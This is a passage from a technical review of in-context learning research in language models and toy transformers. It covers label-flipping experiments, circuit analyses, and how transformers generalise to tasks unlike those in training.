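In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the training tasks themselves, so they could count them. Nobody has a list of the tasks in ordinary text, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks or measure its diversity. We therefore can't use their threshold to work out how much text, or what kind, a language model would need. Their results do suggest that adding more text of the same kind might not help, since below the threshold, more practice on the same tasks made networks worse at new ones.

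The amount of repetition is also unusual. With 32,768 tasks, the main regression network saw each task about 3,900 times, and with 64 tasks it saw each one 2 million times. A language model may see a rare kind of task only a few times, so it has much less chance to memorise that task. Singh and colleagues suggest that transience might be more of a concern for small models that developers train for a very long time, sometimes on repeated data, to make them cheap to run, but their experiments don't show whether this happens in practice.

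Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data with the kind of power law found in natural language. When they made some characters moderately more common than others, in-context learning appeared much later and then faded slowly. If they stopped training early enough, the same network had both in-context and in-weights learning. When they made the imbalance extreme, in-context learning never appeared. A language model might similarly memorise common tasks and use general methods for rare ones, in which case the kind of solution it has learned would depend on the task.

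Larger models aren't necessarily more general. Wider networks memorised more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, and Raventós and colleagues found that making small networks wider or deeper meant they needed more diverse tasks to generalise. But developers usually train larger language models on more text, which probably contains more kinds of task, and this could offset the effect of size.

The biggest obstacle to applying results from toy tasks to language models is that toy tasks have two known solutions, while a language task may have many. Nguyen and Reddy note that realistic tasks have no clear line between memorising and generalising. The arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, for example, fall between the two.

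## Do examples in the prompt teach a task or select a known one?

Researchers can change the examples in a language model's prompt and see which changes matter. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) names two abilities that such experiments can separate. Task recognition means identifying which familiar task a prompt calls for and doing it with knowledge from training. Task learning means learning a new mapping from inputs to labels from the examples in the prompt.

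Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". A model that only recognises tasks needs to detect that the texts are reviews and that the labels describe sentiment. It doesn't need to know which label followed which review. Pan and colleagues express this as

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the new review, $y$ is its label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the reviews and labels in the examples. The prompt on the left presents the examples as pairs, while the one on the right presents the same reviews and labels as two unconnected lists. If the model learns the mapping from the prompt, the two sides differ, because only the pairs show which label belongs to which review.

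When researchers change the labels, a model that can only learn a task from the prompt should score differently from one that can only select a task it already knows. The table gives the expected accuracy of each. For arbitrary symbols, the correct answer is the symbol that the prompt assigns to that kind of review. In the other rows, the correct answer is the true label.

| Labels in the examples | Task recognition only | Task learning only |
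|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | Near chance |
| Flipped ("positive" for every bad review, "negative" for every good one) | High | Near zero |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar" | Near chance | High |

### Random labels

Early results suggested that examples select a task the model already knows. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Using more than eight examples hardly helped, whether the labels were correct or random. If the models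 were learning the mapping from inputs to labels, we would expect more correct examples to help.

With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the team also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples. On classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

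Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups where it had an effect. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples therefore seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. This fits Xie and colleagues' account, in which a prompt selects among concepts learned in training.

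The small drop from random labels is partly a floor effect, though. Several models did no better than chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy. Min and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on only six of the datasets because of the cost, so they had the least evidence about the largest model.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023) got a different result with larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, they flipped the labels on six tasks with two possible answers, using 16 examples per answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had followed the flipped labels as reliably as it normally gave the true ones, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the full drop. Small models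 hardly changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell to around chance but no lower, which helps explain why Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3, found that the pairing of inputs with labels mattered so little.

OpenAI had not published the sizes of some of these models, so the clearest evidence about the effect of size comes from Google's PaLM, which had three versions trained on the same data. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, but the version with 540 billion did much better than chance.

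Wei and colleagues also tested versions of PaLM that had been trained further to follow instructions. These learned "foo" and "bar" better than ordinary PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But their accuracy with flipped labels never fell below chance, while ordinary PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The extra training had apparently strengthened both learning and recognition, but recognition more. Not every kind of instruction training can have this effect, since text-davinci-002 had also received some and still followed flipped labels.

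Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately in GPT-3 and two families of open models, Llama and OPT, on 16 datasets. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels. To measure learning, they removed all hints about the task from the prompt and used digits as labels. They drew a new assignment of digits for every prompt because the models associated "0" with "negative".

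Recognition hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing when given eight randomly labelled examples. Learning improved steeply as models grew and were given more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well when digits replaced the label words as they did with the correct words. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

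GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters could learn arbitrary labels but couldn't follow flipped ones. This makes sense if learning a new mapping and overriding an old one are different abilities. Training doesn't strongly associate any digit with good reviews, but it does associate the word "positive" with them, and a model must override that association to follow flipped labels. A model that fails to do so may still be able to learn from examples. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that recognizing a known task and learning a new one also compete while a model trains.

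Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. A model could recognise that the texts in the prompt are sorted by sentiment and then treat the digits as names for the two groups. Accuracy figures can't show whether a model did this or learned the task from scratch.

### How a model attaches a new label to a class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced what happens inside three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters when the labels are arbitrary. Take a prompt in which complaints have the label "bar" and compliments have the label "foo". In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, the main steps are these:

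1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers attend back to the sentence before it and write the sentence's class into the residual stream. The position of "bar" now holds both the label and the class "complaint".
2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare it with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match.
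3. Another two dozen heads push against the most recent label. Without them, the model tends to repeat whichever label came last.

The copying depends on repeated labels. If no label has appeared twice, the heads in step 2 attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

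Gao and Gao tested whether the class of a sentence matters, rather than the particular sentence, by changing one sentence and keeping its label. Replacing a complaint with a compliment changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18 on average, while replacing it with a different complaint changed them by about 8%.

This counts as task learning, because the model could not have learned from training that "bar" means a complaint in this prompt. But it had already learned the class itself in training. The models never learned to attach labels to some features, such as the third letter of a word, however many examples they saw. Gao and Gao found that the models had no simple internal representation of these features at the point where they were needed. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the label positions, accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 71%, so the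 rest of the circuit could use a class once it had one. In this setting, Pan and colleagues' suspicion is half right, because the examples taught the model a new pairing, but only between a label and a class it could already detect.

The same parts, including the dependence on repetition, appeared in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This casts doubt on the suggestion from the 2023 results that learning arbitrary labels needs a very large model, although sorting simple sentences by topic or sentiment is easier than many of the earlier tasks. Flipped labels seem to demand more of a model. Across the same range of sizes, the models that handled them better were those whose heads in step 3 more strongly suppressed the usual meanings of the label words.

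A preprint by Kim (2025), *Task Schema and Binding*, makes the stronger claim that a model stores the type of task and the specific pairings in separate places. In the first of its two main experiments, Kim copied the output of a late MLP layer from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports. The model's predictions shifted towards food words in every trial. In the second, Kim copied the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt where Tim plays basketball into one where Tim plays tennis, and the model answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

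Kim treats the difference between 100% and 62% as evidence of two mechanisms, but the experiments measured success differently. Shifting probability towards food words is much easier than changing the model's top answer. The two interventions also overlap, because the residual stream already contains the output of the perceptrons before it. Since both prompts about Tim concern sports, the second experiment couldn't show whether the type of task would have changed as well.

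The preprint's explanation of why pairings fail to transfer is based on only 11 failures in one model, and in eight of them the model copied a different answer from the prompt. The preprint also gives contradictory figures for the effect of prior knowledge. In one place, pairings succeed 83.3% of the time when the model already assigns the answer a high probability and 41.7% when it doesn't, but elsewhere the figures are reversed. The distinction between task type and pairing is reasonable, and Gao and Gao's results support something like it, but Kim's experiments don't establish two separate mechanisms.

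### Formal tasks and random tokens

Reviews contain many clues to the task. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), de Wynter tried to remove such clues by using nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, whether a string contains "abcabb", or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. De Wynter gave four models between 0 and 100 examples and collected 1.89 million predictions from each.

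De Wynter starts from a definition of learning used in computer science. A learner $f$ has seen examples from one distribution, $P$. It has learned the task if its error on a dataset $E$ from any other distribution, $Q$, is probably small:

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ must be below one half. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle, because it turns examples into predictions, but whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

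Accuracy rose with more examples and peaked, on average, at 50 to 100, far more than most few-shot prompts contain. De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. With enough examples, these prompts matched or nearly matched the accuracy of prompts with real instructions, so the models were getting most of their information about the task from the examples. This may be because an instruction is only one piece of evidence about the answer, and its share of the evidence shrinks with every example added.

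A model whose accuracy rises slowly over 50 examples could be learning a new task or selecting one it already knows. Selection can also take many examples, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Even a perfect reasoner needs at least ten such answers to single out one rule from 1,000 equally likely candidates, and more if some of the answers fit several rules.

With many examples, the models coped well with changes in the order of the examples and in the proportion of each label. But their accuracy fell under distribution shift, as the test strings became less like the examples. It fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or when an automatic procedure had optimised the instructions. A model that had worked out the rule for even numbers of zeros could apply it to any string it could read accurately. De Wynter concludes that the models rely on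 statistical regularities in the prompt, and that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

Two other results also suggest that the models were not extracting the rules behind the tasks. Average accuracy differed by as much as 31% between closely related tasks, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average on half of the tasks.

De Wynter presents the definition as a rewording of a standard one, probably approximately correct learning, but it is stricter because the usual version assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. A model could fail the stricter test and still have learned something useful from its examples. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so today's models might score differently.

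Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the Pythia models in *Illusion or Algorithm?*. They gave the models prompts built from random tokens and asked them to continue a repeated sequence, copy the item at a certain position in a list, or label a list according to a token it contained. The models could follow these patterns even though the exact sequences are very unlikely to have appeared in training. This is evidence against the idea that in-context learning only repeats memorised text.

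The models did worse, though, when the patterns contained rare tokens. A purely symbolic procedure for copying the second item would work equally well for any item, so Niu and colleagues conclude that the models don't implement an independent symbolic algorithm. But models get little practice with rare tokens and may represent them poorly, in which case even a perfect copying procedure would make mistakes. The results show that the system as a whole depends on token frequency, but not which part is responsible.

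### A circuit that exists before the examples

Yang and colleagues' ABA task also uses random tokens, and the circuit that solves it is already known. Some attention heads turn tokens into variables, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern, and retrieval heads turn the result back into a token. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tracked this circuit in smaller models as the number of examples grew. Google's open model Gemma 2-2B gets 17% of ABA prompts right with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

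Wessel ranked the heads by their causal effect with one, two, four and ten examples, and found that mostly the same heads led every time. If the examples built up the procedure, new heads might instead have joined the circuit as examples accumulated, or a whole stage might have switched on at a certain number. In Gemma, at least four of the top five symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads stayed the same at each increase in the number of examples. The size of their effects changed much more. On the ABB rule, the score of the leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. Llama 3.1-8B behaved similarly, but in Qwen 3-4B the order of the leading heads changed more.

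Wessel then used activation patching to test whether the circuit already works when the model still gets most prompts wrong. The patch copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from a prompt with ten examples into one that contained only the last of those examples and an unfinished line. This raised Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule from 17% to 88%, but patching the same number of heads outside the circuit lowered it to 9%.

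The same method also worked on prompts with no examples, only an unfinished line like "ks ^ ixe ^" that doesn't show the rule. The heads that form variables had no examples to process, so Wessel patched only seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads, of the model's 208 heads. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% for ABA. The model could complete the same line with either answer, depending on which rule the ten-example prompt had followed.

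| Gemma 2-2B | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 17% | 57% |
| One example, circuit patched from ten examples | 88% | 93% |
| No examples | 1% | 8% |
| No examples, circuit patched from ten examples | 56% | 73% |
| No examples, function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| The same, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| The same, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

The patch might carry the answer itself instead of the rule. The ten-example prompt ended with the same unfinished line, so the saved outputs of its retrieval heads probably contained something like "ks". Wessel argues against this explanation because patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 18% for ABA in Gemma. The argument is weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, where the retrieval heads alone gave 48%, compared with 36% for the symbolic induction heads alone and 72% for both. A good part of the effect in Llama could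 come from a copied answer.

Patching only the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with the same rule but completely different tokens avoids the problem. When the receiving prompt had no examples, this gave 23% in Gemma and 39% in Llama. In Llama, different tokens worked about as well as matching ones, so the heads were passing on the rule almost independently of the tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, some of the effect depended on the particular tokens.

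A function vector also largely avoids this problem, because it is an average over many prompts. Wessel added up the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts and inserted the sum at layer 12 while the model ran on a prompt with no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose to 86%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0%. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to apply it to the tokens in the unfinished line. Disabling the symbolic induction heads lowered accuracy much less, since the vector largely replaces their output.

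Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get 86% accuracy. Accuracy was only 2% at the vector's original strength, and it fell back to 22% at 100 times that strength. The experiment shows that Gemma can apply the rule to new tokens without examples if the vector is made strong enough. It doesn't show that examples normally work through this one vector. They probably also supply something the vector lacks, since the vector had so little effect at its original strength.

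Wessel's method also finds only heads that distinguish ABA from ABB, so it could miss mechanisms that both rules share. In a smaller check with letter sequences, where the model had to change "a b c" to "a b d", Wessel found the same three stages in Gemma and the same growth with more examples. The leading symbolic induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but the heads that formed variables were mostly different. Wessel didn't repeat the patching on these sequences and leaves open whether richer kinds of reasoning work the same way.

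### Why a selected ability need not be narrow

In a trivial sense, every procedure a model uses exists before the prompt. Even the networks that learned ridge regression had the method in their weights before they saw any examples in a prompt. Dherin and colleagues' proof that a prompt acts like a temporary edit to the weights applies whether the prompt teaches a task or selects one, so it doesn't settle the question either. Wessel's more specific result is that, for the ABA task, the examples mostly have to indicate which of two rules to use, and a single vector can indicate this instead.

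This looks like selection, but a selected procedure isn't necessarily narrow. It can exist before the prompt and still work on a wide range of inputs. A pocket calculator contains its addition circuit before anyone presses a key. Pressing "+" selects the circuit, which then adds numbers that nobody has ever typed into it. The ABA circuit is similar. A prompt can also select a list of memorised capitals, but the list is useless for a country that isn't on it.

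What a model learns from a prompt can also be narrow. The pairing of "bar" with complaints is new to the model but useful only in that prompt.

The distinction between selecting and learning is also less clear when a procedure has gaps for the prompt to fill. Suppose a model can sort texts into two classes and use any two of 1,000 words as labels. There are 999,000 ways to assign two different words to the classes. In Xie and colleagues' formula, each of these could count as a separate concept, with the model selecting one of them. But training is unlikely to have stored each one separately. A single procedure with gaps for the two labels covers them all, and filling those gaps looks the same as learning if we only see the model's outputs.

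It is more useful to ask how much the prompt has to supply. For antonyms, it only has to indicate the relation. For "foo" and "bar", it has to supply two words and show which goes with which class, and for the regression task it has to supply eight slopes. Experiments with random or flipped labels measure how much of this information a model takes from the examples, but not how general the mechanism that uses it is. Gao and Gao's models could learn an invented label for complaints but not for words with a certain third letter. They had a general way to learn labels, but only a limited set of classes they could apply them to.

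## Can in-context learning handle tasks unlike those in training?

We can't tell how much the third-letter task differed from the tasks Gao and Gao's models saw in training, because nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text. Researchers who train small transformers on mathematical functions, as in the regression experiments, choose the training tasks themselves. Here a task is one function, and a family is a set of functions of the same form, such as all straight lines through the origin.

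Suppose a network trains on lines, $y = ax$, with many slopes between 0 and 1, and on waves, $y = a\cos x$. A test task can then be new in four ways:

| Type of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| New function from a trained family | A line with slope 0.37, if training skipped that slope but included others close to it |
| New region of a trained family | A line with slope −3 |
| Combination of trained families | $y = 0.5x + 0.5\cos x$ |
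| Wholly new family | $y = x^3$ |

### New functions from a trained family

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of 20 numbers. Every training prompt used a new set of 20 slopes, drawn from a bell curve. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, recovers such a function exactly from 20 noiseless examples. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.

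The network must have worked out the slopes from the prompt. It could not have done as well by storing sets of slopes from training and using the closest, because even the best match among all 32 million would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 sets, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network's error stayed close to what it was with 32 million.

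The model also handled noisy outputs after training without noise, and its error rose little when the query was up to twice as large as usual. These tests change the numbers in the prompt but keep the task linear.

In linear regression, a stored function with similar slopes gives roughly the right answer. Modular arithmetic removes this advantage. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used tasks of the form

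$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means taking the remainder after division by 29. A task is one choice of $a$ and $b$, so there are 841 tasks. Changing $a$ by just 1 can move the answer anywhere from 0 to 28. A six-layer transformer could nevertheless solve tasks absent from its training once it had trained on at least 256 others.

He and colleagues propose that the network combines the examples in the prompt. Take the task with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, which the network isn't told:

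1. The prompt shows that the inputs (1, 2) give 13 and the inputs (3, 1) give 14.
2. The query is (5, 5), which equals twice the first pair of inputs plus the second.
3. The same combination of the outputs is 2 × 13 + 14 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 11.

The answer of 40 is correct, since 3 × 5 + 5 × 5 = 40, and the network never needed to find $a$ or $b$. The errors of the trained networks support this explanation. Given one example, a network answered correctly when the query was a multiple of it. Given more examples, a four-layer network also correctly answered many queries that were not multiples of any single example, but a two-layer network did much worse on these. The two-layer network had apparently learned to rescale examples but only partly learned to add them.

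The ability was fragile, though. Networks trained on randomly chosen tasks tended to get stuck, so He and colleagues had to choose the training tasks in groups of four with overlapping coefficients and include every task equally often in each batch. The six-layer network trained on 256 tasks also got worse at new tasks with further training, much as in-context learning faded in the study by Singh and colleagues.

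### New regions of a trained family

The unseen tasks in both experiments were scattered among the trained ones. Goddard and colleagues instead left out a whole region of tasks. They used linear functions with ten slopes, scaled so that the squares of the slopes add up to 1, which makes each task a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a chosen point, the pole. This region is called a cap, and it covers half the sphere when $\phi$ is 90° and all of it when $\phi$ is 180°.

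They trained 12 networks, with cap angles from 15° to 180°, and gave them 50 examples per prompt. Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole.

To see how far this goes beyond picking a stored task, consider a network trained on the 120° cap and a test task 175° from the pole. The nearest training task is 55° away. Using that task would give an average squared error of

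$$\lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos 55^\circ \approx 0.85$$

where $w$ is the true list of slopes and $\hat{w}$ is the nearest one in the cap. The network's error was far lower. An ideal predictor for the training data would also stay within the cap, because it gives no probability to tasks outside. As with the networks that behaved like ridge regression, the transformer generalised because it did not fully fit its training distribution.

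However, the region missing from training was smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the network had to extend what it learned only to the remaining 6%. Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%, so the share of the sphere covered in training can't be the only factor.

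They also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, networks failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks in a narrow cap, networks succeeded only inside it. The networks needed many tasks spread over a wide cap to succeed everywhere. The 120° angle also depended on the setup. It rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy, and for small nonlinear networks it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the team sampled the tasks.

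Theoretical work also suggests that a model can easily handle a task that had no chance of appearing in its training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer trained on diverse tasks makes negligible error on a constructed task with zero probability density in training. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), which studies data generation, describes a network that learned from points forming a face with eyes but no mouth and could then use a prompt whose points formed a smile.

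But Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. A likely reason is that such training leaves part of the input irrelevant. For example, if the tenth slope is always zero in training, the network never has to use the tenth input number. A wide cap includes tasks that depend on every input number.

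### Combinations of trained families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested whether a network that has learned two families of functions can handle their sum. They used the same type of network as Garg and colleagues and began with linear functions of 20 numbers, some using all 20 slopes and others only two. A network trained on both types learned to recognise the type from the examples, and did almost as well on each as a network trained on that type alone.

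On functions with about four slopes in use, its predictions fell between those of the two specialist networks, which hinted that it could blend families. The team therefore trained a network on two more distinct families, lines and cosines:

$$f(x) = \beta x \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) = \beta\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope of the line or the height of the cosine wave, and $\omega$ is the wave's frequency. Each training prompt used either a line or a cosine, while the test functions were convex combinations (weighted averages) of the two.

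For example, half of $2x$ plus half of $2\cos(2\pi x)$ gives $x + \cos(2\pi x)$. At the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its values are 1, 0.25, −0.5, 0.75 and 2. Suppose the query is $x = 2$, where the right answer is 3:

1. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of about 1.27, so it predicts 2.53.
2. The best-fitting cosine with a frequency of 1 has a height of about 1.17, so it predicts 1.17.
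3. A learner that knows it can add the families can find both parts, given the frequency. At $x = 0$ the line contributes nothing, so the wave's height is 1. At $x = 0.25$ the wave contributes nothing, so the slope is 1. The prediction is 2 + 1 = 3.

Choosing the better of the first two predictions doesn't give 3, and neither does any weighted average of them.

The trained network fitted lines and cosines well, but its predictions for combinations of the two became erratic when both parts were large. When one part dominated, the predictions were reasonable because a line or a cosine alone was already a good approximation. The network also failed on cosines with rare frequencies, which appeared in only about 100 of its billion training prompts. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the possible tasks than on any general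 ability built into transformers.

The training data contained no sums, though, so even an ideal predictor for those data would have ruled them out. The experiment therefore shows that training on separate families doesn't teach a transformer to add them, but it doesn't show whether a transformer could learn to do so from a few sums.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained two networks on four families of waves: $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ and $\cos 2x$, each multiplied by a random number. They also trained each network on a fifth family, which was another single wave, $\sin 3x$, for one network and weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ for the other. Both networks had the same amount of training. The table gives their average squared errors on weighted sums after 31 to 40 examples. Random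 guesses within a function's range would have an error of about 0.1 on sums of two waves and 0.36 on sums of all four.

| Waves in the test function | Network trained on single waves only | Network also trained on one type of sum |
|---|---|---|
| sin x and sin 2x (the trained sum) | 0.0394 | 0.0001 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.0608 | 0.0002 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.0470 | 0.0053 |
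| cos x and cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 |
| sin 2x and cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| All four | 0.1840 | 0.0007 |

Across the six types of sum that were new to both networks, training on one other type lowered the average error by a factor of about 30. The training clearly transferred, even from sums of two waves to sums of four. It helped on every type except sums of sin x and cos x. The first network could already handle those, perhaps because adding two waves of the same frequency gives a single wave shifted sideways.

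The second network may have learned to add waves in general, or only to fit these four waves at the same time. Every test used the same four waves, so the results can't show which. A better test would add a fifth wave that had appeared in training only on its own.

Multiplication was harder. Training on one type of product lowered the average error on products from about 0.020 to 0.005, and training on four types lowered it to 0.002, although these averages include the products used in training. Training on one type didn't help with cos x times cos 2x. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on functions such as $x^2$ and the absolute value of $x$. Although Llama 3 had already been trained on a huge amount of text, it could use one function inside another only after the fine-tuning had included some examples of this.

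They found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 2 to use software tools. On requests that needed several tools, a version trained on single tools got 24.1% right without examples in the prompt and 26.3% with them. A version trained on combinations of tools, though not the ones in the test, got 29.0% without examples and 32.0% with them. Most of the advantage was present even without examples, so the result is weaker evidence about in-context learning than the experiment with waves.

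### Wholly new families

If a prompt fits none of the trained families, a network can still use the closest one. Suppose it was trained on lines, $y = ax$, and parabolas, $y = ax^2$, and the examples follow $y = x^3$ at the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best line has a slope of 3.4, and its squared errors add up to 14.4. The best parabola is flat, and its squared errors add up to 130. The network should therefore use the line, and more examples at these inputs won't change that. At $x = 3$ the line gives 10.2, but the right answer is 27.

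Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other families. With enough examples, the transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic data as an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. A transformer trained on all three families performed close to whichever single-family transformer did best, even on new families such as cubic functions and square roots.

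They also proved a version of this for an ideal predictor trained on several groups of linear functions. If $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the shares of two groups in training, the predictor weights them in the ratio

$$\frac{\tilde{\pi}_\alpha}{\tilde{\pi}_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w)$$

The term $\Psi_\mu$ compares how closely the inputs in the prompt resemble each group's training inputs, and $\Psi_w$ compares how well each group's typical function fits the examples. Under some conditions on the prompt, $\Psi_w$ can't be negative if group $\alpha$ has the lower error. The predictor therefore favors the group that fits better, unless the inputs favor the other group. The theorem doesn't establish which term is larger when the two disagree. It also covers only a choice between groups of linear functions, so the evidence for a choice between different families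 of functions comes from the experiments.

A family of functions that seems new can also be contained in the training family. Garg and colleagues' model, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could learn linear functions too, but those small networks can represent linear functions exactly.

Invented labels are a much easier kind of novelty. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks had to calculate a score with a linear rule and then give the label that the prompt used for that score. Networks trained on a greater variety of labels were better at using labels they had never seen. But this variety no longer helped when the hidden rule became quadratic. Gao and Gao found the same limit in language models.

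### How well training and test tasks align

Within a single family, it is possible to measure how new a task is. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, did this for linear regression. They described the training and test tasks by their covariance matrices, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, which record how much the slopes vary from task to task and which of them vary together. The simplest measure of misalignment is

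$$\frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of slopes and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the slopes vary independently, this is just each slope's variance in the test tasks divided by its variance in training, averaged over the slopes.

If two slopes have training variances of 1.8 and 0.2, the measure is 1 when the test tasks have the same variances. It falls to 0.56 when all the test variation is in the first slope, with a variance of 2, and rises to 5 when it is all in the second. Training included little variation in the second slope, so a test that depends on it is hard, even though such tasks are possible under the training distribution. If a slope never varied in training, the measure would be infinite, which fits the failures on tasks at right angles to the training tasks.

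The team's full measure also accounts for the number of training tasks, the length of the prompt and the noise, because a network can't learn the variances perfectly from limited data. They derived it for a simplified attention model, but it also predicted which test sets would be hardest for an ordinary two-layer transformer, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simple ratio did nearly as well, at 0.96.

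Surprisingly, adding training tasks can make a network worse at test tasks that depend on rarely varied slopes, and training on exactly the tasks in the test isn't always best. When there are few training tasks, it can help to concentrate on the slopes that vary most, because the network then learns a few important slopes well instead of many badly.

Alignment measures the degree to which a task is in distribution, instead of classing it as in or out, but only for linear regression. A covariance matrix of slopes can't measure how far a line is from a cosine, and nobody knows what the equivalent of a slope would be for tasks in ordinary language.

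### What "out-of-distribution" leaves out

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for different things. He and colleagues apply it to pairs of coefficients missing from a training list that included many of their neighbours. Garg and colleagues treat new slopes from the same bell curve as part of the training distribution, although the network had never seen those slopes either. Goddard and colleagues use the term for tasks on the far side of a sphere from the training tasks, and Yadlowsky and colleagues use it for sums of functions from different families. One network could pass the first test and fail the last, so a claim that transformers do or don't generalise out of distribution is hard to interpret unless the test is specified.

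In these experiments, networks handled new functions after training on enough different functions from the same family. They handled new regions when the training tasks were also widely spread, and new combinations after training on at least one combination of the same type. When tested on new families, they used the closest family from training. A table of stored tasks could not produce the first three results, but each depended on training that had already varied the feature that was new in the test.

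As training data grow, fewer test tasks belong to new families, so a large language model can succeed on more of the test without getting any better at the tasks that do. This complicates any conclusion about whether such models can handle tasks unlike those in training.

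## Are the representations that drive answers the abstract ones?

Test scores can't distinguish general ability from wide coverage in training, but examining a model's internal representations might. A model that uses a single representation of "opposite" across formats should be able to find opposites in a format it has rarely seen, while one with a separate representation for each format might not. Function vectors clearly drive answers, and Opiełka and colleagues tested whether they are also abstract by comparing them with concept vectors.

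### Two ways to choose attention heads

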